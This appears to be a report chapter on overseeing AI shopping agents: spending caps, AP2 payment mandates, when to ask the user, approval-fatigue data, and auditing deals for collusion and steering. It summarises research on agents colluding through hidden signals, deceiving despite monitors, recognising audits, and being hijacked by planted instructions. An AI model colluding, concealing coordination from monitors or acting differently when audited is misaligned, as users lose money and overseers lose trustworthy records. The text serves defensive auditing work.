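The deployer can look for favouritism before release by keeping the deal fixed and changing the relationship between the agents. In one set of runs, a mock dealer mentions that it runs on the same model as the buyer's agent, and in another it doesn't. The dealer otherwise keeps the same model, minimum price and script throughout. Changing its model would confuse the results, because the new model might bargain better. The deployer can also compare an agent that remembers ten friendly deals with this dealer against a copy without those memories, or have the dealer propose a private channel in pleasant, neutral words.

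Small effects take many runs to detect. If prices typically vary by about 300 from one run to the next, a tester needs around 16 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 300, and about 140 for a difference of 100. Language models can run these negotiations cheaply enough for most deployers to afford this.

When the price rises, the tester should read the messages to see what the agent did differently. It may have stopped questioning the dealer's claims, disclosed the user's limit or skipped a rival dealer it normally contacts. Researchers have studied concealed communication between agents, so an innocent-looking transcript doesn't rule out coordination. The price comparison still works in that case because it measures the user's loss, however the agents arranged it.

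## Deciding what the agent may commit to without asking

Tests before release measure how often an agent fails, but they can't stop the next bad deal from going through. A bad deal is easiest to stop just before the agent commits, when the user can still turn down a price of 9,600 with a single message. After that, she needs the dealer's goodwill, a refund policy or a lawyer to undo it.

An agent that asked permission for every message would save its user very little work. The deployer has to decide which limits software can enforce by itself and which decisions should go to the user.

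### Limits that need no attention from the user

A spending cap comes first because it limits the worst case. With a cap of 10,000, a hijacked agent can't pay 15,000, as long as ordinary code checks the price and the model can't alter that code. The cap doesn't protect against overpaying below that limit, so it allows 9,600 as readily as 9,000. A deployer can do better by setting two limits, one of 10,000 that the agent must never exceed and a lower one, such as 9,000, above which it must ask. The lower limit can also help the agent haggle, because it can truthfully say that it has no authority to go higher. It should say so late, since a dealer who hears it early has little reason to accept less than 9,000.

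The cap should cover the total price, or a dealer could agree to 9,800 and then add a warranty for 900. A category limit addresses this more directly by restricting what the agent may buy, for example to one car from a short list with no extras. In Anthropic's office market, an agent stayed within its budget but bought its user a second, identical snowboard, which only a limit on the kind of purchase could have prevented.

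Another safeguard is a list of allowed counterparties. If the agent can pay only dealers on the list, a planted instruction can't send the money to a stranger. But a buyer with fewer sellers to choose from loses bargaining power, and a deployer that writes the list could leave out dealers who pay it no commission. It is better to let the agent talk to any dealer but pay only those on the list, and to have it ask before adding one.

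Limiting what the agent can disclose protects the user's bargaining position. A March 2026 paper by the UK's digital regulators, as summarized by a law firm on Mondaq, recommends that agents, like employees, get data only on a need-to-know basis. A car-buying agent needs to know the model and the delivery address, but not the user's salary. It can often bargain without knowing her maximum price, which the mock deals described earlier show to be at risk. Some facts are harder to withhold. If her lease runs out on Friday, the agent has to know that to arrange delivery, but a dealer could use it against her. Code that scans outgoing messages will catch "Friday" but may miss a hint such as "we're in a bit of a hurry".

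Making the agent wait before it commits makes invented deadlines less useful to a dealer and gives slower dealers time to quote. The delay helps only if a person or another program examines the deal in the meantime, and another buyer may take the car while the agent waits.

The last control is the user's own approval. It is the only control that draws on preferences she never wrote down, but it is also the one most easily weakened by overuse. Her approval restrains only the agent unless the dealer and the bank can check it.

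### What the user signs

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, for this purpose in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for secure login. AP2 is built on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user has authorised. A digital signature is a code computed from a document with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the document and whether it has changed since.

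The first version of AP2 had three mandates, which *Agents of Commerce* describes. An intent mandate set rules for a purchase, such as the size, color and maximum price of a pair of shoes. A cart mandate described the sale, and a third mandate authorized payment. The current version, set out in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two mandates, each of which can be open or closed. An open mandate states the user's conditions, and a closed one records the final deal.

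| Mandate | What it records | Who signs it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout (the intention) | Acceptable items and sellers | The user | The seller |
| Closed Checkout (the basket) | The seller's final, signed basket | The agent, or the user if she is present | The seller |
| Open Payment (the spending limits) | Price range, permitted payees and cards | The user | The company that holds her card details, the card network where there is one, and the seller's payment processor |
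| Closed Payment (the payment) | The exact amount for that basket | The agent, or the user if she is present | The same companies |

Suppose the user wants the agent to buy while she is asleep. The agent first repeats back what it thinks she wants. Then a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code rather than a language model, shows her the conditions and asks for something like a fingerprint. Her approval creates the two open mandates, which name her agent's public key so nobody else can use them.

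Once the agent has agreed on a car, the dealer signs the basket. The agent then signs the two closed mandates. Each contains a hash of the basket, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the basket. The company holding her card details checks the payment against her limits and releases a payment token for this purchase. The dealer checks the basket against her conditions, and the processor checks that the token belongs to this basket. Each then returns a signed receipt. A dealer that can't tell whether the car meets her conditions can refuse to proceed until she approves the purchase in person.

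If she is awake, the process is simpler, because the trusted surface shows her the final basket and she signs it herself. This protects her from an agent that misreports the price, because the price she sees comes from the basket the dealer signed.

Dividing her authorization into two mandates also limits what each party sees. The seller receives the list of acceptable items, while the payment companies receive her price range. But AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* allows a seller to act as its own payment processor, and a dealer that did so could see her maximum. The price of this car would already be settled by then, but the dealer could use her maximum if the sale fell through and negotiations resumed.

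### What a valid mandate doesn't prove

If every check succeeds, the mandates are good evidence that the user authorised a purchase of this kind, from this dealer, within this price range. They don't show whether 9,600 was a good price. The built-in conditions cover sellers, items, amounts, total budgets, payment methods, dates and repeat purchases. If the maximum is 10,000, a deal at 9,600 meets it just as a deal at 9,000 would, even if the agent was bribed, hijacked or careless.

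Developers can add new kinds of condition to AP2 if they define how to evaluate them. A new condition could require a price no more than 3% above a published valuation, which would at least catch the worst prices. Loyal bargaining is much harder to turn into a condition, because the evidence for it is in the agent's messages and in which dealers it never contacted. Neither the dealer's software nor the bank has access to that information.

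Used cars also fit the format badly. The built-in item condition matches item numbers, so the user can approve three particular cars, but not "any blue hatchback under 60,000 miles". For that, she would need either a custom condition or to have the agent ask her once it has found a car.

A signature is also better evidence that the user agreed if only she controls the key that made it. AP2 lets the company providing the agent sign with its own key after the user approves on a screen. If that company earns a commission on the sale, the proof that she agreed comes from a business that wanted her to agree.

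AP2 doesn't specify how to decide disputes, and a mandate doesn't determine whether an agent that exceeds it can still legally bind its user.

### Payments with no question at all

Other payment schemes require much less from the user. Mao and colleagues describe x402, started by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, which puts payment inside an ordinary web request. An agent requests data from a server, the server returns a price and payment instructions, and the agent pays and repeats the request. Nobody approves the individual payment. The Machine Payments Protocol, from the payments company Stripe and the blockchain Tempo, works similarly, but also lets an agent put money in escrow and draw on it as it uses a service, so the deposit acts as a rough spending limit.

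In early 2026, Mao and colleagues considered the Machine Payments Protocol the most mature of the schemes they surveyed. They called AP2 a research proposal with no widely adopted implementation, though that may have changed since.

Paying this way makes sense for a weather forecast that costs a fraction of a cent, because interrupting the user would be more trouble than the purchase is worth, but it would be reckless for a car. AP2's developers offer sample code that combines the two approaches, using x402 to move the money and AP2 mandates to record the authority to spend it.

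### When a question is worth asking

Between the weather forecast and the car, a deployer needs a rule. Let *p* be the chance that a deal is bad, *d* the chance that the user would notice if asked, *L* what she would lose if a bad deal went through, and *c* the cost of interrupting her. The agent should ask when:

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose 2% of deals are bad, the user would catch half of those if asked, and each interruption costs her 4 (ten minutes of her time at 24 an hour). The agent should then ask whenever the possible loss, *L*, exceeds 4 / (0.02 × 0.5), or 400. It should ask before buying a car if it could overpay by 600, but not before buying a phone case, because the wrong case would lose her far less than 400. If she can return a purchase for a full refund, *L* is only the trouble of returning it.

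The deployer can estimate *p* from mock deals, and *d* by showing test users deliberately bad offers and counting how many they reject.

The rule leaves out the cost of good deals that users reject, as people sometimes do, especially when a question makes them nervous. If the user refuses 1% of good deals and loses 400 each time, that adds 0.98 × 0.01 × 400, or about 3.9, to the cost of every question. The threshold then nearly doubles, to about 790.

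The result is most sensitive to *d*, and 50% may be much too optimistic.

### How often people catch a bad action

The best evidence comes from programming, where agents have long asked permission before running commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "approval fatigue" when people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. That rate alone doesn't show that users approve requests carelessly, because most commands are safe. If 3% of requests were dangerous and users rejected only those, the approval rate would also be 97%.

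In an experiment described in the same post, an outside firm had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent on coding tasks without telling them what it was measuring. At some point in each session, the firm replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. With refusal rates this low and the other numbers unchanged, the threshold for asking rises steeply.

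| Share of bad deals the user catches | Loss above which asking is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 50% | 400 |
| 17% | about 1,180 |
| 13.6% | about 1,470 |
| 5% | 4,000 |

If the user caught only 5% of errors, asking her about a 600 overpayment on a car would no longer be worthwhile. Trivial questions therefore do harm beyond the time they take. If buying the wrong car would cost her 5,000, a question about it is worth 17 to her when she catches 17% of errors, but only 5 when she catches 5%.

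Shoppers may do better than these testers. The testers had no code of their own at stake, and a price is easier to judge than a line of code. Anthropic also ran the study to support a product that replaces permission requests with an automated check. But even if shoppers were three times as careful, they would miss most bad deals.

The automated check blocked 89.0% of the same commands and missed 116. The testers caught only 6 of those 116, so requiring both approvals would have raised the share blocked to just 89.6%. For purchases, a deployer could build a similar check, such as a second model that compares each deal with the user's instructions and with other dealers' quotes, but nobody has shown that this would work as well on prices as on commands. If the deployer earns commissions, someone else should run the check.

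People also find ways around questions that annoy them. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for a type of command. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among users with 750 sessions. If a shopping agent asks about every purchase, its users are likely to look for a way to turn the questions off too.

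What the agent asks also matters. The coding agent's users rejected only 3% of requests about single commands but 39% of the plans it proposed. Some of those rejections were probably matters of taste, but a plan does give a person something to evaluate. "Approve 9,600?" gives the user very little to judge the price by. A better question would add that two other dealers quoted 9,100 and 9,300 for similar cars.

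Without such comparisons, users asked for approval will catch some failures far better than others. Almost anyone would notice that the agent was about to buy something they already own. But people with the weaker agents in Anthropic's office market didn't notice that they got worse prices, so a simple request for approval would probably not have helped them.

### Frequent check-ins or more autonomy

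One argument for frequent check-ins is that an agent knows little about its user, a problem that held back the agents in Anthropic's book market. A short question halfway through the bargaining ("would you take the older car for 500 less?") can correct a misunderstanding that no spending limit would catch. The UK regulators' paper also calls for clear thresholds at which agents defer to people, particularly where a decision could change someone's legal position, as buying a car does. It warns against human review that is only a rubber stamp. Anthropic let the agents in its office market close deals without asking, but said in a footnote that it didn't think agents should be deployed this way.

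The argument for autonomy is that asking causes delays and users have limited attention. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports an Anthropic study of its own staff, in which agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. A car dealer may not wait that long. Much haggling is also low-risk. If the dealer refuses an offer of 8,500, for example, the user loses nothing.

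As users gain experience, they seem to approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often when something looks wrong, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. A deployer can support this with a live view of the agent's conversations and a button that stops the agent.

Anthropic is reportedly working on the same question for negotiation. On 18 October 2026, the Financial Times reported that the company was consulting law firms about how lawyers represent a client while respecting a fair outcome. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic is examining "negotiating norms" for agents whose users have conflicting interests, including how often an agent should seek human guidance and how far it should trust other AI systems without becoming increasingly suspicious of them. It has also considered giving agents a digitally signed document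 containing the user's instructions and the rules the agent must follow. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön* compares this document to a power of attorney. These accounts of what the company is considering come from unnamed sources, and Anthropic declined to comment, so they don't establish what its agents will do.

Lawyers are a sensible model for check-ins. A client typically gives a lawyer authority to settle within a range, and the lawyer checks with the client about anything outside it. The user could also specify in advance, in a signed document, how generous the agent may be. Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* reports that in the book market, agents told to make sure everyone got a book accepted a lower-ranked one twice as often as agents told to be ruthless. Some users would be happy with that and others wouldn't, so the agent could ask each user at the start.

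On present evidence, a few well-informed questions are better than many small ones. The agent should confirm its instructions at the start, haggle freely within them, and ask before making any commitment that could lose the user more than the threshold. It should also ask when something comes up that the user couldn't have foreseen, such as accident damage that the listing left out.

### A mandate for the car

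Suppose the user has picked three similar used cars from three dealers, all of whom accept AP2. She will pay up to 10,000 and is willing to answer a question or two. With the original numbers, the agent may make a payment of up to 400 without asking, so it can leave a small deposit but must ask before buying.

| Term | What she sets | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | One of three listed cars, with no extras | The dealer's check of the Checkout Mandate |
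| Dealers | The three dealers selling them | Checks by the dealer and the payment companies |
| Deposit | One refundable deposit of up to 200, within seven days, without asking | The open Payment Mandate |
| Purchase | Up to 10,000 including fees, only with her approval | Her own signature on the closed mandates |
| Bargaining | Offers of up to 9,000 without asking, all subject to her approval | The deployer's code |
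| Disclosure | The car and delivery area, but not her maximum or her deadline | The deployer's code, which keeps the maximum from the model and scans messages |
| Generosity | No concessions for goodwill | The agent's instructions |
| Delay | 24 hours between the first acceptable offer and the purchase | The deployer's code |

She signs the deposit terms in advance, as open mandates. The deposit limit appears there as 20,000, because AP2 defines the amount range in whole cents. But one example in AP2's documentation gives an amount in this field as 100.50, so the deployer should test that every company reads the figure the same way.

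By the second day, one dealer has offered 9,600, another has offered 9,300, and the third hasn't replied. The second dealer says someone is coming to see the car that afternoon. The agent can't tell whether this is true, so it pays the 200 deposit to hold the car for a day. Overnight, the third dealer offers 9,000.

The agent then asks its one question, on a screen that shows all three offers, the differences between the cars, any commission the deployer would receive, and the deposit she would have to reclaim. She chooses the car at 9,000 and signs. Even if the second dealer kept the deposit, she would have spent 9,200 in total, still less than his price.

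The signed record now shows that she approved this car, from this dealer, at 9,000. It doesn't show whether the dealer would have taken 8,600, or whether the agent left a cheaper fourth dealer out of the search results she picked her three cars from. To find out, someone has to examine the agent's messages and compare this deal with many others.

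## Auditing completed deals for collusion and steering

To find out whether collusion or steering raised the price of a finished deal, an auditor needs that deal's records and usually those of many other deals.

### What to keep from each deal

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The user's instructions, and any that the deployer added | Whether the agent broke a limit or had orders the user never saw | Why the agent broke a limit |
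| Every message and page the agent read or wrote | Planted instructions, leaked limits, open promises between agents | Coordination that the agents never put into words |
| Offers seen and rejected, including the search results | Whether the agent passed over a cheaper car | Sellers that the search never returned |
| The model version, its settings and the agent's stored memory | Nothing alone, but an auditor needs them to rerun the deal | How a retired model would have behaved |
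| Payments from sellers to the deployer | Whether the deployer earned more on the deals its agent chose | Whether the payment caused the choice |

*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a corporate purchasing agent whose audit trail records its supplier evaluations, the steps of each negotiation, each time software stopped it from revealing confidential information, and the decisions people made. A consumer service also has to record what it earns from each seller.

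The deployer should save rejected offers, which are easy to lose because nobody needs them once the sale is complete. Without them, an auditor would see nothing unusual in a price of 9,600, even if another dealer had quoted 9,100 for a similar car. The deployer should also save the full list of matching sellers before its software ranks and shortens it. Otherwise, an auditor can't tell whether a missing dealer had no suitable car or was removed by the software. Who should hold these records is a separate problem, since the deployer may not want anyone to read them.

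### Reading the conversation

The obvious way to check a deal for collusion or steering is to read what the agents wrote. A person can read a few conversations, but a service with thousands of deals needs a language model to do most of the reading.

*Thinking Out Loud* (2026) tested a model that monitored negotiations and raised an alert when the seller seemed to be deceiving the buyer. The researchers checked 60 alerts by hand and judged 50 correct (83.3%). For the two larger seller models, 37 of 40 alerts were correct, compared with only 13 of 20 for the smallest, whose conversations were sometimes incoherent. Since the researchers checked only alerts, they don't know how many deceptions the monitor missed. Sellers that knew about the monitor negotiated differently, and apparently less well, but still concealed things.

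Other research suggests that a monitor could miss a lot of collusion. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026), agents colluded at blackjack by hiding information about the cards in their public signals. Even strong Claude models couldn't tell the colluding games from honest ones without examples to learn from. When given examples of collusion, Claude Sonnet caught 11 of 20. Rose and colleagues also examined another group's experiment, in which agents colluded without being told to. Those agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes.

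The same researchers had more success detecting collusion from the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it works. In the blackjack games, their best detector for each model ranked a colluding game above an honest one at least 99% of the time. The method worked only partly on collusion that arose without instructions. It also requires access to the activations, which a deployer that rents its model from another company may not have.

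Agents' messages can also look more collusive than their actions. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave two agents in a cooperating team a private channel. GPT-5.4 scored their messages for collusion from 0 to 5, and a formula measured whether the pair had gained at the expense of the rest of the team. When the researchers told the pair to maximise their joint reward, the message score rose by at least a point for 15 of 19 models, and the pair's advantage also rose for 15. But the two measures barely agreed on which models were worst (correlation −0.14). Some agents planned to collude but then chose ordinary actions.

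When the pair had only their normal instructions, the judge's score rose by a point for just 2 of the 19 models, while the pair's advantage rose for 11. Any increase in advantage counted, however small, so chance alone would produce one for about half of the models. These results are therefore weak evidence of how much collusion the judge missed.

An AI judge is more useful when it has a narrow question to answer. In *Sticky Collusion*, the judge decided whether two agents had promised to accept each other's work or had agreed on a shared rule for doing so. For either to count, one agent's statement had to respond to the other's. The researcher used the judge only to classify how collusion began, and calculated how often it occurred from the agents' recorded decisions. An auditor of car deals could likewise ask a model whether the agent revealed the user's price limit, and use ordinary code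 to check the prices.

### Comparing prices with a benchmark

An auditor can also ignore what the agents wrote and examine their prices. This is easy in a simulation, because the researchers know the costs and the demand. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) includes a simulated regulator that compares two sellers' prices with the competitive level and penalises the sellers for exceeding it. The penalties fell mainly on periods of sustained high prices and faded as prices came back down. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) measures collusion with the profit-gain index described earlier, which requires both the competitive and the monopoly profit, and a real auditor rarely knows either.

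The practical benchmark for a used car's price is what similar cars sold for. If every dealer in town holds its price at 9,600, the benchmark is also 9,600 and the deal looks normal. To check for steering, an auditor can compare purchases from dealers who pay the deployer a commission with those from dealers who don't. If the first group charges 200 more for the same model and mileage, the commission may be the reason, but those dealers might also sell better-maintained cars or include a warranty.

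Some collusion doesn't raise or lower any one agent's prices. In the car auctions discussed earlier, suppose two dealers bid for a user's car, and each bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 8,000 and 10,000. If the bids are independent, the highest bid averages about 9,333. If the dealers always bid the same amount, each dealer's bids have the same average and spread as before, but the highest bid averages 9,000, so the owner gets about 333 less.

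Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* that a test of one bidder's history can't detect this, however much data it has. They also looked for the pattern in language models by having twenty models, each under three different prompts, bid in simulated auctions. After removing everything that public information explained, they found a correlation of 0.053 between the bids of two agents built on the same model and 0.0001 between those of agents built on different models. A correlation of 0.053 would cost the owner in the example only about 10, so sharing a model does not seem to cause much of this harm by itself.

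Comparing two bidders' histories makes collusion easy to detect in a simulation, but it is much harder to detect in a real market, where honest bidders respond to the same events. Xu and colleagues studied 77,684 bids from auctions on the Ethereum blockchain and found that the bids of ordinary pairs were already strongly correlated. To wrongly flag only 5% of those pairs, a test would have to ignore any correlation below a cutoff of between 0.50 and 0.81, depending on how the researchers cleaned the data. Collecting more bids wouldn't lower the cutoff.

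They recommend that regulators instead count the independent decision-makers in a market. In the blockchain auctions, 40 bidding identities belonged to 23 operators. Five dealers bidding for a car provide less competition than they seem to if one company controls three of them.

### Replaying a deal with one thing changed

A replay audit compares the agent's result with its own results under slightly different conditions, so it needs no outside benchmark. The auditor loads the same model version, instructions and memory, then reruns the negotiation several times unchanged to measure how much the price varies by chance. The auditor then changes one thing and repeats the runs, as Fish and colleagues did when they tested whether concern about price wars kept their agents' prices high.

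| What the auditor changes | What stays the same | What a better result for the user suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's model | Instructions, dealer, commission | Weak bargaining, if the gain appears with most dealers |
| One message or page, which the auditor removes | Everything else | Compromise |
| The counterparty, replaced by a stand-in with no shared history | The dealer's minimum price and bargaining style | Collusion with the counterparty |
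| The commission, which the auditor removes or moves to another dealer | The cars, prices and dealers | Steering |

Suppose the user paid 9,600 for a car and the unchanged replays average 9,590. Using a stronger model as the agent lowers the price to 9,540, and substituting a stand-in dealer with the same minimum price makes no difference. When the auditor removes the dealer's commission of 300, the agent writes to a second dealer and buys an identical car for 9,050. If enough runs give the same result, the commission is the best explanation for most of the loss. As a further check, the auditor can move the commission to the second dealer, because a steered agent should then prefer him.

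The auditor has to rerun the deployer's ranking software as well as the language model, since the commission may affect the search before the model sees any cars. Even then, the test can miss steering. If the deployer trained the model on sales that earned commissions, the model may have learned to favour certain dealers and will keep doing so when its instructions no longer mention the commission. Replacing the model would then improve the price, which makes the steering look like weak bargaining. The auditor can distinguish the two by checking whether the price improves with every dealer or mainly with those who pay commissions.

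Replacing the counterparty can mislead an auditor in both directions. In *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026), collusion broke down when Q-learning programs were paired with partners they hadn't trained with. A swap would be an excellent test if all agents behaved this way, but language models can continue colluding with new partners. In *Sticky Collusion*, the agents that remained after a swap still accepted most of the unverified work, and Luo and colleagues found that language models with a more collusive history tended to sustain or rebuild collusion later. An auditor who changes only the counterparty may therefore see no difference and wrongly clear the agent, so some replays should also start with the agent's memory erased.

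A new partner can also change the result for innocent reasons. Luo and colleagues found that two Q-learning programs trained separately could earn less than the competitive profit when paired, because neither had learned to respond to the other. A worse price with the original dealer could also come from a mismatch between two agents, so the auditor should try several stand-ins.

Replays are also less realistic when the counterparty was a person. The dealer's recorded replies fit only the messages he received, so once the agent writes something new, the auditor has to simulate his answer. A deployer could also design its agent to behave well whenever it detects an audit. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) raises this problem for any test with simulated inputs. It compares the problem to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars recognised the official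 test and polluted less while it ran. An audit that replays real deals with few changes is harder to detect, but an agent may still recognise it.

### How many deals an auditor needs

Small losses are hard to see in one person's purchases. Suppose the auditor is looking for an average overpayment of 2.45, the amount that separated buyers with the stronger and weaker agents in Anthropic's office market. For each deal, the auditor subtracts the price in the changed replay from the price in the unchanged one. Suppose these differences have a standard deviation of 10, which is an assumed figure. The number of deals needed is:

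*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 10 / 2.45)² ≈ 131

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the auditor an 80% chance of detecting the overpayment if it exists. The number of deals needed depends heavily on the assumed standard deviation. If it were 20, the auditor would need about 520 deals.

A user who makes ten such purchases a year would need 13 years to collect 131, and the deployer would have replaced the model many times by then. Looking at individual deals wouldn't help her much either, because if the differences follow a bell curve, she would see a loss in about 60% of deals with the overpayment, compared with 50% without it.

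Someone with pooled records has a far easier task, because a service that handles 1,000 deals a week collects 131 in a day. An average loss of 2.45 per deal would cost its users about 127,000 a year, although no single user would have much reason to complain. The 131 should be different deals, because replaying one purchase 131 times gives a precise answer about that purchase but very little information about the others.

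### Auditing sellers from their own sales data

These replays don't expose collusion among competitors, because the other dealers' high quotes stay in the record whatever the auditor changes. To detect collusion, a regulator has to examine the sellers.

Hartline and colleagues propose an audit that uses only the audited seller's data. A colluding seller passes up immediate profit by not undercutting its competitors, and the audit estimates how much. For each round, the seller's software records the price it charged, how much it sold, and the probability it gave each possible price. The software has to vary its prices at random so that the auditor can estimate what would have happened at other prices.

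Suppose a dealer's cars cost him 8,000 each. He quotes 9,600 to 90% of the people who enquire and 9,300 to a random 10%. At 9,600, 30% of them buy, which gives him an average profit of 480 per enquiry. At 9,300, 50% buy and his average profit is 650. He therefore loses an average of 170 in profit each time he quotes the higher price. A dealer who was competing would notice this and lower his price.

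The general calculation considers every rule, σ, that replaces each price the seller charged with some other price. Over *T* rounds, with *c* as the cost of each item and *x*(*p*) as the amount sold at price *p*, the average gain from following the rule is:

(1/*T*) × Σ [(σ(*p*) − *c*) × *x*(σ(*p*)) − (*p* − *c*) × *x*(*p*)]

The gain from the best possible rule is the seller's calibrated regret. In the example, the best rule replaces 9,600 with 9,300, and the regret is 0.9 × 170, or 153 per enquiry. The seller passes if the estimated regret plus a margin for error is below the regulator's limit.

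A simpler audit would compare the seller's profit with what it could have earned from one fixed price. Hartline and colleagues show how a seller could cheat that test. In their example, the seller can recognise buyers who won't pay much, so it offers them 0.30 and charges everyone else the collusive price of 0.66. No single price would earn more, so the seller passes the simpler test. The full audit finds that the seller would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66.

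Passing the audit shows that the seller's prices were close to the most profitable response to the market it faced, for at least one believable level of cost. It doesn't show that prices were low, since a seller can respond honestly to competitors who are overcharging. The result also applies only to the period audited, so a seller that decides at random whether to collude passes if it happened to compete during that period.

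**How much data it needs.** The number of rounds that guarantees a reliable result is:

*T* = 2 × ln(2*k*²/α) × (*k* × *P* / *r*)² × (1/π + 1)²

Here, *k* is the number of possible prices, *P* is the highest price, *r* is the target level of regret, α is the permitted chance of error, and π is the smallest probability with which the seller uses any price. If a seller has five possible prices and uses each at least 5% of the time, the formula gives about 61 million rounds for a target regret of 5% of the highest price and a 5% chance of error. The seller could meet the 5% minimum by choosing uniformly at random among the five prices a quarter of the time, which few firms would accept.

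This number is a worst-case guarantee, and an audit may work with much less data. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, used a million rounds in a simulation. They acknowledge that the method is better suited to online markets with very frequent sales. A used-car dealer would not sell enough cars for it to work.

This version of the audit also lets a seller avoid some prices. If the seller never charges 9,400, for example, the audit assumes the seller would have sold as much at that price as at the next lower price it charged. This assumption counts against the seller, so the seller can pass only by providing enough evidence.

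The most serious practical problem with this audit is that the regulator may not know the seller's costs. At a cost of 8,850 per car, for example, both of the dealer's prices would have earned an average of 225 per enquiry, so his regret would be zero. Hartline and colleagues found the same problem in their simulation, where two Q-learning sellers reached prices above the competitive level. One seller's regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, well above an example limit of 0.006. When the regulator allowed for a cost as high as 0.3, the estimate fell to about 0.003 and the seller passed. The researchers suggest that regulators investigate which costs are reasonable in each market.

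Failing the audit doesn't prove collusion either. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that the audit fails sellers whose software makes statistical mistakes as well as those whose software has learned to collude. Hartline and colleagues think this is acceptable, because good pricing software is easy to get and a firm has little reason to use bad software. That argument may justify making a firm replace its software, but a failed audit would be a poor basis for accusing the firm of running a cartel.

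Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that a competitor can exploit the software of a seller that passes the audit and draw it into high prices, which raises another objection to the audit. Hartline and colleagues reply that the competitor would fail the audit, since two sellers can't both have regret close to zero while keeping prices above the competitive level. This is a good answer if the regulator audits every seller, but a much weaker one if some are abroad or set their prices by hand.

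Xu and colleagues argue that their matched bids would also pass. Honest bids in their model already have some randomness, which creates regret, and matching the bids adds no further regret. They proved only part of this and tested the rest in simulations.

**Querying the pricing software directly.** Eschenbaum and Meylahn freeze two sellers' pricing programs and record what each would charge after every possible pair of previous prices. This requires no cost or sales data. With three possible prices, there are nine pairs. In a competitive example, the paths from all nine lead straight to the low price. In a collusive example, a price cut leads to a round of low prices that punishes the cut, then back to the high price. The auditor looks for a single pair of prices that many of the paths pass through.

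Across 1,800 pairs of trained Q-learning programs, this and two related measures correlated with the profit-gain index at between 0.57 and 0.67 in absolute value. But the method misses sellers who punish a price cut forever, because their prices never return to the high level. The tests also covered only programs that always give the same answer in the same situation. A language model's answers vary and depend on everything it has read, so an auditor couldn't list every situation to ask about.

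### What a flagged deal justifies

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when the problem is rare. Suppose an auditor checks 10,000 deals, 1% of which are tainted by collusion or steering, using a test that catches 90% of the tainted deals and wrongly flags 5% of the others. The test would flag 90 tainted deals and 495 clean ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
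| Tainted | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Sound | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged deals, about 15%, are tainted. If the auditor cancelled every flagged deal, 495 users and their dealers would lose a sound deal. For half of the flagged deals to be tainted, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9%.

In *Thinking Out Loud*, 83.3% of the checked alerts were correct, but that figure depends on how often the simulated sellers lied. If real dealers lie less often, a larger share of alerts will be false.

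A flag is still useful, because it raises the chance that a deal is tainted from 1% to 15%. If a second test with the same accuracy made independent mistakes, about 77% of the deals that failed both would be tainted. But two AI judges may make the same mistakes. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026), which uses some language models to assess others, warns that models with similar training may all miss the most common failures. So the second test should use different evidence. If an AI judge flagged the conversation, the auditor can check the payments or replay the deal.

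A flag should therefore open an inquiry and leave the deal in place. The auditor can begin with the easiest checks, such as whether the deployer earned a commission and whether the agent ignored a better offer. If either raises concern, the auditor can replay the deal and ask the dealer for his records. How to treat a deal after collusion or steering is proven is a separate question.

Meanwhile, the deployer can reduce the risk to other users. *Agent-Native Applications* describes a system that monitors agents for patterns over several months, such as accepting unusually poor margins from newly found suppliers. The system then lowers the amount the agent can commit to without asking, or requires a person to review deals with those suppliers. If the suspicion is wrong, users will have answered a few extra questions, but no purchase will have been reversed.

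## Establishing whether the user is legally bound by the deal

Even if an auditor proves that an agent handled a purchase badly, the user may still owe the dealer 9,600. Whether she does depends on where she and the dealer are, because contract law differs between countries and, in the United States, between states.

Courts have said little about agents built on language models. Amazon brought the best-known lawsuit over a shopping agent against the AI company Perplexity in California in November 2025, but that case is about whether the agent may use Amazon's website without Amazon's permission. No published decision from 2026 appears to settle whether a user must honour a deal that such an agent made for her. Lawyers have to reason from statutes written for simpler software, and from cases about trading programs, chatbots and human agents.

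### Whether there is a contract if nobody read the terms

In most of the United States, two programs can make a binding contract without their users' knowledge. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has adopted in some form, allows this. Massachusetts's version, the General Court's *Section 14*, lets "electronic agents" form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar effect in New York, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

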